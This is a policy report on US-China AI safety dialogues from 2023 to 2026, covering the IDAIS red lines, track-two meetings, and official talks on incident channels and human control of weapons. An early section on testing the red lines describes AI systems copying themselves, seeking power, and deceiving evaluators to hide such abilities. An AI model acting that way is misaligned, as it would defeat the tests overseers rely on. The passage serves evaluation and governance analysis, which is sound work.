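IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would require developers to show, by experiment or mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross the red lines. How fully they could show this depends on how each red line is worded.

The line on *autonomous replication or improvement* rules out any system that can copy or improve itself, or create another of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. Evaluators can test copying fairly directly by placing a model on an isolated network, giving it access to its own parameters and seeing whether it sets up a working copy on another machine. Improvement is harder to test because engineers already use AI to write code for new AI systems, so evaluators would have to decide how much of that work a model may do before it counts as improving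 itself.

The line on *power seeking* says that no system should take actions to "unduly" increase its power and influence. Nobody can test this as written, because the statement doesn't specify how much power is too much. An evaluator could run a simulated company and watch whether the model takes administrator rights it doesn't need. That would reveal some bad behaviour, but a model that passed might still act differently in a real company.

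On *assisting weapon development*, the signatories would forbid systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers can measure part of this by giving one group the model and another only the internet, then comparing their work. The London signatories cite controlled studies in which models substantially helped people write virology protocols. Writing a protocol is still some way from making a weapon, and researchers can't ask volunteers to complete the remaining steps. Somebody would also have to decide how much help is "substantial". The same line forbids violating the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but whether something violates them is a legal question that a test of the model can't answer.

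The *cyberattack* line is the easiest to test. It forbids systems that can autonomously carry out attacks causing serious financial loss or equivalent harm. An evaluator can build a replica of a company's network, let the model attack it and estimate the cost of the damage. By April 2026 the London group believed frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and in July agents broke into Hugging Face. Some systems had probably crossed this line within about two years of the Beijing meeting.

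The line on *deception* covers systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would cross any of the other lines. A test can catch a model deceiving people but can't prove that a model is honest, because a model good enough at deception would pass. The possibility of deception also weakens every other test, because a model might hide that it can copy itself or help with a weapon.

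Several of the lines are stricter than they may first appear, because they concern what a system is *able* to do. A model that could run a damaging cyberattack would cross the line even if it refused every request to do so. Developers often rely on refusals and restricted access to make a capable model safe enough to release, so a government that adopted the Beijing wording literally would have to ban some models that their developers consider safe.

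### American companies and Chinese experts in Geneva

Companies had begun a less public exchange before the first IDAIS meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, the Financial Times revealed in January 2024. Governments knew about the meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which relays the Financial Times report. DailyAI reported that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend.

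The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, said he wanted to draw attention to the "vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" of widely used AI models, according to a Financial Times quotation reprinted in The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). The participants discussed misinformation and threats to social cohesion, according to Firstpost. They planned further meetings on technical ways to make AI systems follow each society's laws and cultural norms.

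It is less clear which topics the conveners excluded. The plan for later meetings suggests the participants weren't trying to agree on one set of values for AI, since each society would keep its own. The conveners presumably excluded commercial secrets too, but this is a guess based on the companies' interests.

ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. So American developers could explain their concerns to Chinese academics, who might pass them on, but couldn't ask the largest Chinese technology companies to match a safety measure. Tencent and Baidu have since worked with Microsoft, Google and Meta on security standards for language models under the Geneva-based World Digital Technology Academy, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*, though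 it is easier to agree on such standards than on delaying a product.

Chinese technology companies and think tanks also held informal talks with American counterparts shortly before the September 2026 summit, according to Olcott, Leahy and colleagues in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*. Participants on both sides feared that very powerful systems could escape control. But in an essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American laboratories to slow down and urged measures to preserve their lead over China. Xiao Qian, whose institute took part in the talks, said the essay left Chinese safety experts worried and disappointed. Unlike a scientist at IDAIS, a chief executive can speak for a company, so such a statement can undo some of the goodwill from private meetings.

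### The institutes behind the meetings

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does technical research on AI safety, organised the first IDAIS meeting, as it recounts in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). It then acted as fiscal sponsor of the Safe AI Forum, which allowed the younger organisation to operate under FAR.AI's legal and financial structure. The Safe AI Forum has organised every IDAIS meeting since the first. It reaches Chinese policymakers mainly by arranging meetings between the scientists and officials, as it did in Beijing and Shanghai. Its chief executive, Fynn Heide, led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI in March 2026.

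Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, who signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, co-led *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The study compared 44 American and Chinese documents to find subjects on which the two countries already hold similar views.

The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) is much closer to a government. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) write in *International AI safety dialogues* that the central government and the city of Beijing fund it, that it has developed frontier models itself, and that they know of no American equivalent. Its founding chairman, current chairman and director all signed the Beijing statement. BAAI can therefore bring in people who understand the technology and have connections to the state, but foreign participants can't easily tell when they are speaking only as scientists.

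Shanghai AI Laboratory, another government-backed institute, co-hosted the 2025 meeting, and two of its researchers signed the statement. The meeting was held around the time of the World AI Conference, China's main annual gathering on AI, which gave the scientists access to visiting officials. Hinton discussed safety privately with Chinese officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The city also had reason to help. Yao told Yicai Global that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance.

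Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, mostly works as a go-between. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, and its newsletter explains Chinese debates to foreign readers. After Trump and Xi agreed to an official dialogue in May 2026, Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarised what scholars at Tsinghua, Fudan and a leading state think tank hoped the talks would cover. It reported that Cai Cuihong of Fudan welcomes exchanges on testing methods but thinks China would reject risk assessments defined by Washington alone. Concordia AI's technical work includes setting up a working group with NTI, in which Chinese, American, British and EU experts focus on testing models for dangerous biological capabilities, according to NTI's *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks*.

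China's AI Safety and Development Association has the most formal role. It launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries, but it is a network of existing organisations. Tsinghua, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory belong to it, so some of the same people can take an idea from an IDAIS meeting into a body that represents China abroad. That is a plausible route to policymakers, but it doesn't give the association power to make Chinese companies submit models for testing.

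### Advice for organisers

The report that describes BAAI's funding is mainly a guide to running such meetings. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published it on 31 October 2023, the day the Oxford scientists released their statement. Heide co-wrote the guide and was the press contact for the statement.

The guide draws partly on earlier meetings about dangerous technologies. The most relevant were the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control, starting in 1957. Guest and colleagues also drew on the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, a recent series of workshops on AI ethics, handbooks on track two dialogue, and their own work. They acknowledge that they didn't search for cases systematically, that the handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts, and that they had limited experience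 of AI safety dialogues. Their advice is sensible, but it isn't based on measurements of which dialogues succeeded.

The Pugwash conferences lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend donors who are not seen as hawkish or dovish towards either country. By that standard BAAI was a risky partner, but a meeting in Beijing without a well-connected Chinese host might never have reached senior officials.

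The guide also recommends that participants investigate questions together rather than negotiate. Technical questions help because they more often have a right answer. Organisers should make clear how little influence some participants have over their employers, so that others don't feel betrayed when a company acts against its scientist's advice. Nobody should reveal who said what. Organisers may also keep some names secret because attendance could damage a participant's career, though well-known names give the results more authority.

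IDAIS publishes the names of its signatories and gains authority from them. The Geneva meetings were secret, so companies could attend without having to defend the decision in public. Both followed the guide's advice to include people from third countries, which makes a meeting look less like a contest between the United States and China.

The guide suggests that organisers consider publishing a summary. Like the memos on AI failures that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged, a summary can show each side that the other takes safety seriously, and rival developers can read it too. But a statement that everyone must sign turns part of the meeting into a negotiation, which Guest and colleagues wanted to avoid. Reaching agreement may also require vague words, such as "unduly" in the Beijing red lines.

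The guide warns that meetings can do harm. Discussing powerful AI may excite people about building it, participants may give away technical knowledge, and governments may suspect them of conducting their own foreign policy. The guide suggests avoiding military applications, because national security encourages people to think about winning. The Brookings and Tsinghua participants did discuss military applications, and they had the expertise in military crises that computer scientists usually lack.

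### Twelve dialogues, and many of the same people

Kimmel reports that Concordia AI has counted 12 track-two dialogues on AI between China and the West. A column in Jewish World Review mentions a dozen track 1.5 and track-two discussions since 2023, which may be the same count. Concordia AI was probably counting series of meetings rather than individual meetings, since three series alone account for 13 meetings. IDAIS has met five times, the companies met twice in Geneva, and Brookings and Tsinghua held six rounds between February 2024 and June 2026. The count also covers "the West", so some of the 12 may have few or no American participants.

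The dialogues cover a fairly broad range of subjects. Brookings and Tsinghua focus on military crises, IDAIS on extreme risks from frontier models, and the NTI group on biological tests. Other dialogues overlap more. Three days after the London meeting ended, a delegation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* arrived in Shanghai to discuss loss of control, the subject of several IDAIS statements. Singer, at the Carnegie Endowment, also convenes track-two talks on AI.

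The participants vary much less. Bengio, Yao and Russell have signed all five IDAIS statements. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who helped start the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Tsinghua was also represented in Geneva. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of a separate scientific exchange in May 2026, lists Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who also signed the Shanghai statement.

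Repeated meetings between the same people can build trust, and Guest and colleagues advise organisers to balance that benefit against the value of new contacts. But 12 dialogues draw on the same few Chinese institutions, so their routes into the Chinese government are not independent. If Tsinghua lost its influence or its permission to meet Americans, several dialogues would suffer at once.

### Tracing the proposals

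Ideas have passed from one IDAIS statement to the next. The Oxford signatories called AI safety a "global public good", and that phrase became the theme of the Venice meeting, where the scientists also cited the Beijing red lines. It is much harder to trace a proposal from these statements to a text that binds a company or a government.

Zhipu AI is the most promising example of a company that the dialogues may have influenced. Its chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and two months later the company joined the safety pledges that developers made at the Seoul AI summit, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. Companies at Seoul promised to set thresholds, similar to red lines, beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. The meeting in Beijing may have made it easier for Zhipu to sign. But Anthropic had published its own thresholds before the first IDAIS meeting,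 so the idea could have reached Seoul without the scientists' help. No leading developer is known to have accepted the request for a third of research spending.

The idea of red lines has spread further among campaigners. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the organisation helped launch before the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call asks governments for enforceable limits. The report covers loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, all subjects of the Beijing statement. The campaign gives the idea a larger audience but does not oblige any government to adopt it.

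Scientists' statements don't necessarily influence the official texts that follow them. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the danger of losing control of AI, at a British summit that opened the day after the Oxford scientists released their statement. Diplomats would have negotiated most of the declaration before then.

In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as wanting AI to be "always under human control". According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI. It came a year after scientists had discussed the same danger with Chinese officials in Shanghai, but DigiChina doubts that Xi meant the same thing as the scientists. An essay published the day before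 the speech in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal used a broader idea of control that included preserving human judgment.

Chinese leaders could also have heard about loss of control from advisers at home. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's World AI Conference that self-improving systems could escape control. He had far more direct access to the leadership than a foreign scientist, and he did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements.

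Chinese official statements have little wording in common with the scientists' statements. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition" at the World Economic Forum in 2025, a phrase the Oxford signatories had already used, but it is a common one and the match may be partly due to translation. In September 2026 China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates its classification of risks. The foreign ministry's description of it, in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), includes the scientists' concern about AI "getting out of control" but doesn't credit them. No IDAIS proposal has an established link to a Chinese standard.

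There is less evidence that the dialogues influenced Washington. The organisers describe sessions with senior Chinese officials at two of the first four meetings but none with serving American officials. Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors resembles the London statement, and he announced it about a month after the scientists met. But Tsinghua didn't post the statement until 27 May, nearly two weeks after the Trump-Xi summit. Bessent and the scientists may both have been reacting to the same advances in AI, since a Chinese state think tank was also citing Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning that month.

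People who attend these dialogues may also expect too much from official talks. Kimmel asked six participants in track-two or AI safety work and seven former US officials to rate 12 possible subjects for a government dialogue. The track-two group thought progress was more feasible than the former officials did on nearly every subject. Kimmel recruited all 13 through personal contacts or referrals, so the poll is only suggestive, but the former officials had experience negotiating with China on behalf of a government.

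## How the official talks were prepared and run, 2023 to 2026

The two governments have tried twice to establish official talks on AI. Biden and Xi began the first attempt near San Francisco in November 2023, which led to one meeting of officials, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Trump and Xi began the second in Beijing in May 2026. It is unclear whether their officials held the further meeting they had promised for November.

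| Stage | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' decision | November 2023 | May 2026 |
| Wait until officials met | Six months | Four months |
| American lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury |
| Chinese lead | A department of the Foreign Ministry | Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs the trade talks |
| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | One item in a round of trade consultations |
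| Outcome of the meeting | Two readouts, no agreed measure | Agreement to create an incident channel |
| Next meeting | None took place | Due in November 2026, unconfirmed |

### What the leaders asked for

When two presidents announce a dialogue, they usually leave their officials to work out its purpose. Ryan Hass, who helped run an earlier state visit by Xi, explained in the Brookings podcast that Trump and Xi already knew in May they would meet again in September, so announcing a dialogue created an expectation of progress by then. Officials with nothing to show would have embarrassed their president. Biden and Xi did not meet again until November 2024, a year after their announcement, so the officials preparing for Geneva had no such deadline.

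The American instruction in 2026 was vaguer than the Chinese one. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between governments. The White House made no formal announcement, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted at the time, so the American position had to be inferred from interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were possible but hard for competitors to agree on.

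*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a summer 2026 analysis by the Asia Society, an American think tank, treats Washington's silence as an early sign that its institutions were less ready for the talks. Trump's own words suggest a simpler reason, that he wasn't sure he wanted rules. The Straits Times reported that in September, after agreeing to the incident channel, he was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

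### One day in Geneva

Both countries sent officials below ministerial rank to Geneva. Two officials led the American delegation: the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC, the president's foreign-policy staff) and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator.

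Asia Society notes that China's Foreign Ministry has a Department of Arms Control, which deals with some AI issues, but did not put it in charge. The ministry instead chose its department for North America, which manages the whole relationship with the United States. Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady that relationship, as it had once seen talks on climate change, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for AI risks. This is an inference from who attended, but the readouts support it.

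In their readouts, the US called the talks "candid and constructive", and China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both governments said they wanted to keep talking. But at the talks, the US also raised the misuse of AI, "including by China", without giving details in public. Geopolitechs interprets this as a reference to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. China objected strongly to US restrictions on its AI industry, including the limits on chip exports.

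Each side therefore raised a complaint that the other's delegates could not resolve. The Foreign Ministry's North America department has no authority over surveillance inside China, and the US Commerce Department administers the chip rules. The two sides also disagreed about where the world should make rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, while the Americans spoke more loosely of building a global consensus. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a plan for any specific project.

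Hass calls the Geneva talks "shambolic". He thinks the diplomats hadn't done the groundwork, so each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and of what the meeting should achieve. He spent those years outside government in the Brookings dialogue, not as a negotiator, and he gave no details of what went wrong in the room. The readouts fit his account, but they are also what one would expect from two well-prepared delegations that disagreed.

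Those readouts are also the closest the governments have come to defending the talks, but they are a weak defence because officials call almost every meeting constructive. China's Commerce Ministry used nearly the same words to describe trade talks in September 2026 and a meeting about farm goods in November.

Geopolitechs makes a stronger case for the Geneva meeting. It argues that this was a first meeting, meant to prepare for later talks rather than produce agreements, and that officials calmly discussed one of the most sensitive subjects between the two countries. The nuclear commitment Biden and Xi made six months later may also count in the talks' favor, though participants in the Brookings dialogue claim some of the credit for it.

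### Why there was no second round

A second round of talks had seemed likely in August 2024 but never took place. Asia Society says the channel ended because the US administration changed in January 2025. It argues that the main reason the channel did not survive the change was that it was run by diplomats and NSC staff rather than by an institution with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

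This argument makes some sense, because NSC staff usually leave with the president they serve, whereas a testing institute could keep its engineers and its contacts with a Chinese counterpart. But it doesn't explain why nothing happened between August 2024 and January 2025, when Biden was still president. One or both governments may have preferred to wait for the result of the November election, though that is a guess.

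Asia Society's own evidence also shows that technical institutions aren't safe from politics. The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. So the Geneva channel might have ended even if CAISI had run it.

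Lack of interest is a likelier explanation for why the talks did not resume in 2025. According to Geopolitechs, many people expected Trump to restart them, but his administration was lukewarm and its dealings with China over AI were mostly about chips and computing power. The Geneva talks had also produced no result that either country had reason to protect. By May 2026 AI models had improved sharply, and Bessent cited the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos as a reason the two countries were going to talk.

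### New York and Washington, September 2026

In 2023 the presidents announced a channel, and their officials then had to find a use for it. In the second attempt, in September 2026, ministers agreed on a specific measure a few days before the presidents met, and the presidents then approved it.

The ministers met in New York on 20 September for the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American team, which included the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. They discussed tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment, among other things. Xinhua's account, carried by China Daily, mentions AI in only one sentence.

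Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel during the weekend's talks, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). He then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on it and that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (ifeng, 21 September 2026).

This is close to the preparation that Hass had recommended in July. The ministers had agreed that a line should exist but had left the harder questions for later. Berkowitz noted that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the line, or what each government would tell the other.

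### A "first dialogue" two years after Geneva

On 24 September the Commerce Ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. His statement is accurate because the earlier Geneva talks took place outside that mechanism, under the Foreign Ministry.

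Some news reports omit the qualifier "under the economic and trade consultation mechanism" when they call the September talks the first AI dialogue. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a report of a few lines, makes the claim once with the qualifier and once without it. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, leaves it out entirely.

Both governments treat the New York talks as the start of a new series. The White House wrote that the "next meeting" would take place by November, which implies that one had already happened. The Chinese wording also refers to a next dialogue.

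### Two texts and two names

The White House published its fact sheet on the Washington summit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own list of outcomes. The two documents agree in substance that the dialogue will cover the benefits of AI as well as its risks, that the two governments will set up a channel for incidents, and that the next meeting is due in November. A caption to Gilad Abiri's 2026 essay in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, gives the same three points.

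The American text uses "super intelligence" (SI) where the Chinese one uses "AI", and Chinese accounts have not adopted the American term since. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), had Xi speaking of "AI". Bessent continued to say "SI".

The difference is harmless in an announcement, because the Trump administration uses "SI" for all AI. It could cause trouble in a more detailed agreement, because many people in the field use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human. One article from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, uses "SI" for AI in general, then quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans".

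If the two governments promised to report any accident involving "SI", an official who wanted to avoid reporting one could say that the system was an ordinary model and not a superintelligence. The Chinese term would not allow this. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts wrote their glossaries to catch this kind of problem, and a one- or two-sentence definition in both texts would probably solve it.

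### Shenzhen, 19 November

Bessent described the American plans most fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. According to The Straits Times, he also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

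China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for the two countries to carry out what their leaders had agreed and to widen cooperation in trade, science and culture, but proposed nothing specific on AI. This fits Xiao Qian's complaint in September that Beijing had let the United States shape much of the agenda.

Trump and Xi met nine days later, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told Fox News afterwards that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the same summit, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may have meant that he would accept rules made with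 Xi but not by a world body, or he may equally have been tailoring his remarks to two audiences.

The summit's main result on AI was the understanding on military decisions, which Bessent announced in a television interview the next day. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included it. In reports of the interview, Bessent did not mention exchanging testing methods, the most practical item in his 10 November speech.

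The Geneva talks produced two official readouts that outsiders could compare line by line, while much of what is public about the 2026 talks comes from Bessent's interviews. An interview is quick and lets a minister describe an understanding without first agreeing on the wording with the other side. But the Chinese government has not accepted Bessent's wording and could later say that it had agreed to something narrower.

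### Did the November meeting take place?

Whether the two governments met their deadline depends partly on what counts as a meeting of the dialogue. In September Bessent said that officials would discuss AI in Shenzhen, and in his November speech he again linked the dialogue to the summit there. The governments met the deadline if they both count whatever their officials discussed in Shenzhen.

United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate round for 27 November, and that their teams were working online and in person on the agenda, participants and topics. The newspaper didn't say who had confirmed the date. It said Bessent had announced the preparations on 10 November, but The Straits Times' account of his speech that day mentions only Shenzhen.

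No report of AI talks on 27 November is known, from either government or the press. This is some evidence that they did not take place, because China's Commerce Ministry has promptly announced other meetings under the two countries' trade arrangements. A new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

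On the other hand, AI is a more delicate subject than farm goods, and the governments might have wanted to keep a working meeting quiet. The round may also have been delayed. United Daily News gives the agreed deadline as the fourth quarter of the year, which would allow a meeting as late as the end of December. Most likely, officials talked about AI around the Shenzhen summit and the separate round was either late or private, but a single official notice could show otherwise.

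Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives them another chance to discuss it. On 3 December this meeting, their fourth of the year, was days away, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The trade talks that contain the AI dialogue seem secure for now. On 4 December He Lifeng told Ian Bremmer, head of the consultancy Eurasia Group, that the two countries would keep using them to settle differences. 24 Chasa's *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“ Иън Бремър*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, does not mention AI in its summary of their meeting.

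### What changes when finance and trade officials lead

The most obvious change is in the rank of the officials leading the talks. He Lifeng is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party. Bessent is in the cabinet and, according to Mint, is the lead American official on relations with China. The people who led the Geneva talks ranked well below them and would have needed permission for almost anything new, whereas Bessent and He could agree on an incident channel within days.

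Trade ministers also meet often to discuss tariffs, and AI can be added to the agenda of these meetings. Geneva was a separate event, so someone had to organise a second one and persuade both governments that it was worthwhile. But at trade meetings AI has to compete for time with tariffs and farm purchases, and if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks will end too.

Chips are now easier to bargain over. In Geneva, the Chinese complained about export limits to officials from the NSC and State Department. In November 2026, the Treasury and the NSC directed and wrote the latest chip rule, though the Commerce Department issued it. He can therefore raise the subject with someone who helps make the policy.

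That gives Beijing a reason to keep attending. It also creates a risk that one side will withhold cooperation on safety until it gets concessions on chips, or that Washington will offer a looser rule in exchange for a promise it can't check. The Treasury is responsible for both the cooperation and part of the competition, so Bessent's counterparts have good reason to connect them, although he says that competition between the two countries does not affect the understanding on military AI.

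Defence fits badly into this arrangement because the Treasury has no authority over the armed forces, yet the treasury secretary told the public what Trump and Xi had agreed on military matters. The Korea Times lists several meetings between defence officials that autumn. One group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss communication in a crisis. Another met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen, to discuss unsafe encounters between the two forces. The militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow because American officials disagree about it.

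These people would have to turn a rule about human involvement into orders for ships and aircraft. The newspaper's account of their meetings does not mention AI. They may have discussed it privately, but there is no public sign that either government has connected the two sets of talks.

Asia Society also doubts that the Treasury has the staff for the job. The department isn't normally a major participant in American AI policy, and Bessent's small team will have to coordinate many agencies that want to take part. A Treasury secretary may also focus on his department's usual concerns, such as the stability of banks and the security of payment systems. AI poses real risks to both, but these are different from the risk of losing control of AI.

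### Who can test a model, and who can decide anything

Asia Society mainly argues that neither government has a single institution with all the skills a serious dialogue would need. It divides the work into five functions and finds that they are spread across different places on each side.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
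| Security | National Security Agency; cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the army |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Planning commission; industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury for this dialogue | Foreign Ministry; Commerce Ministry for trade |
| Political decisions | The president and his staff | Xi and the senior party leadership |

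On the American side, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let it examine their systems, but it cannot stop a release. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency does narrower work in a top-secret setting. Since April 2024, it has tested whether Anthropic's models could help someone make nuclear or radiological weapons.

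The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, has far more political weight than CAISI but is an awkward choice for a first meeting with China. An executive order of June 2026 has the security agencies and CAISI jointly test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order asks developers for up to 30 days' access before release, but they can refuse.

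China has stronger legal powers over AI companies. They must register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and developers of large models must pass a security assessment. But the regulator mainly oversees online information and data, and no Chinese agency is specifically responsible for judging the extreme risks of frontier models. The institutes that come closest to doing so can't speak for the state. One of them, the Beijing Academy of AI, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for American officials.

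He Lifeng's powers are also limited. He is responsible for finance and trade and has influence in the planning commission. Other leaders oversee science policy and the industry ministry, and the security services and the army report to others. Asia Society thinks Cai Qi, who is Xi's chief of staff and oversees the internet regulator, could matter more than the negotiators because he can bring a warning about AI directly to Xi.

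If the two sides wanted to compare their tests for whether a model could shut down a power grid, Bessent and He could quickly agree to do so. The American engineers who know how to run such a test work for CAISI, but under the June order the threshold for a dangerous result is classified, since publishing it could reveal what American cyber forces can do. The NSA would therefore want a say in what CAISI disclosed. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory might be able to run a similar test, but they would need permission to discuss power grids with Americans, and China's Commerce Ministry could not grant it.

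Even purely technical talks could create suspicion on both sides. Chinese researchers argue that they can't properly assess a system's safety without access to it, which officials in Washington can interpret as a request for American technology. Chinese officials see CAISI and the NSA working closely with American laboratories and conclude that the laboratories are becoming part of the security state.

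Asia Society calls the general problem an "expertise-authority gap", the phrase Xiao Qian used in September. The phrase is convincing as a description of the two governments but less convincing as an explanation of why earlier talks failed. A government can send a good delegation without putting every skill into one agency. China brought officials from four supporting agencies to Geneva, and the meeting still produced nothing. The nuclear commitment of 2024 and the incident channel of 2026 also show that leaders can make simple promises without any institution that tests models.

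The gap matters more when engineers have to carry out a promise. Asia Society predicted that approval from the top, without agencies to follow it through, would produce "a channel, not a process". The incident channel was still not running nearly two months after the leaders approved it. Asia Society's argument would lead one to expect this delay, although two months is not long for such work and Asia Society expected the whole process to take at least one or two years.

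Its analysts also say that if Zeng Yi joined the Chinese team, it would suggest that Beijing wants a technical discussion. Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations. Xinhua's account of the New York round names only one member of the Chinese team, He Lifeng.

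## What the two governments have said about human control of weapons

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons, and both governments published the understanding. Trump and Xi reached another in Shenzhen two years later. It apparently also covers other military action, but the public knows of it only through Bessent.

### The nuclear commitment made in Lima

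Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024 at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They issued no joint statement, so their commitment on nuclear weapons appears only in the two governments' separate readouts. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says that both men "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same wording in the English version of *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

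The surrounding text differed more. The White House added that the leaders wanted to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but the first Chinese readout included neither point. About three and a half hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a second account, from its spokesperson, titled *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). It included both points and used "affirmed" for the nuclear commitment, so by midday in Beijing the two governments' accounts of AI matched almost completely.

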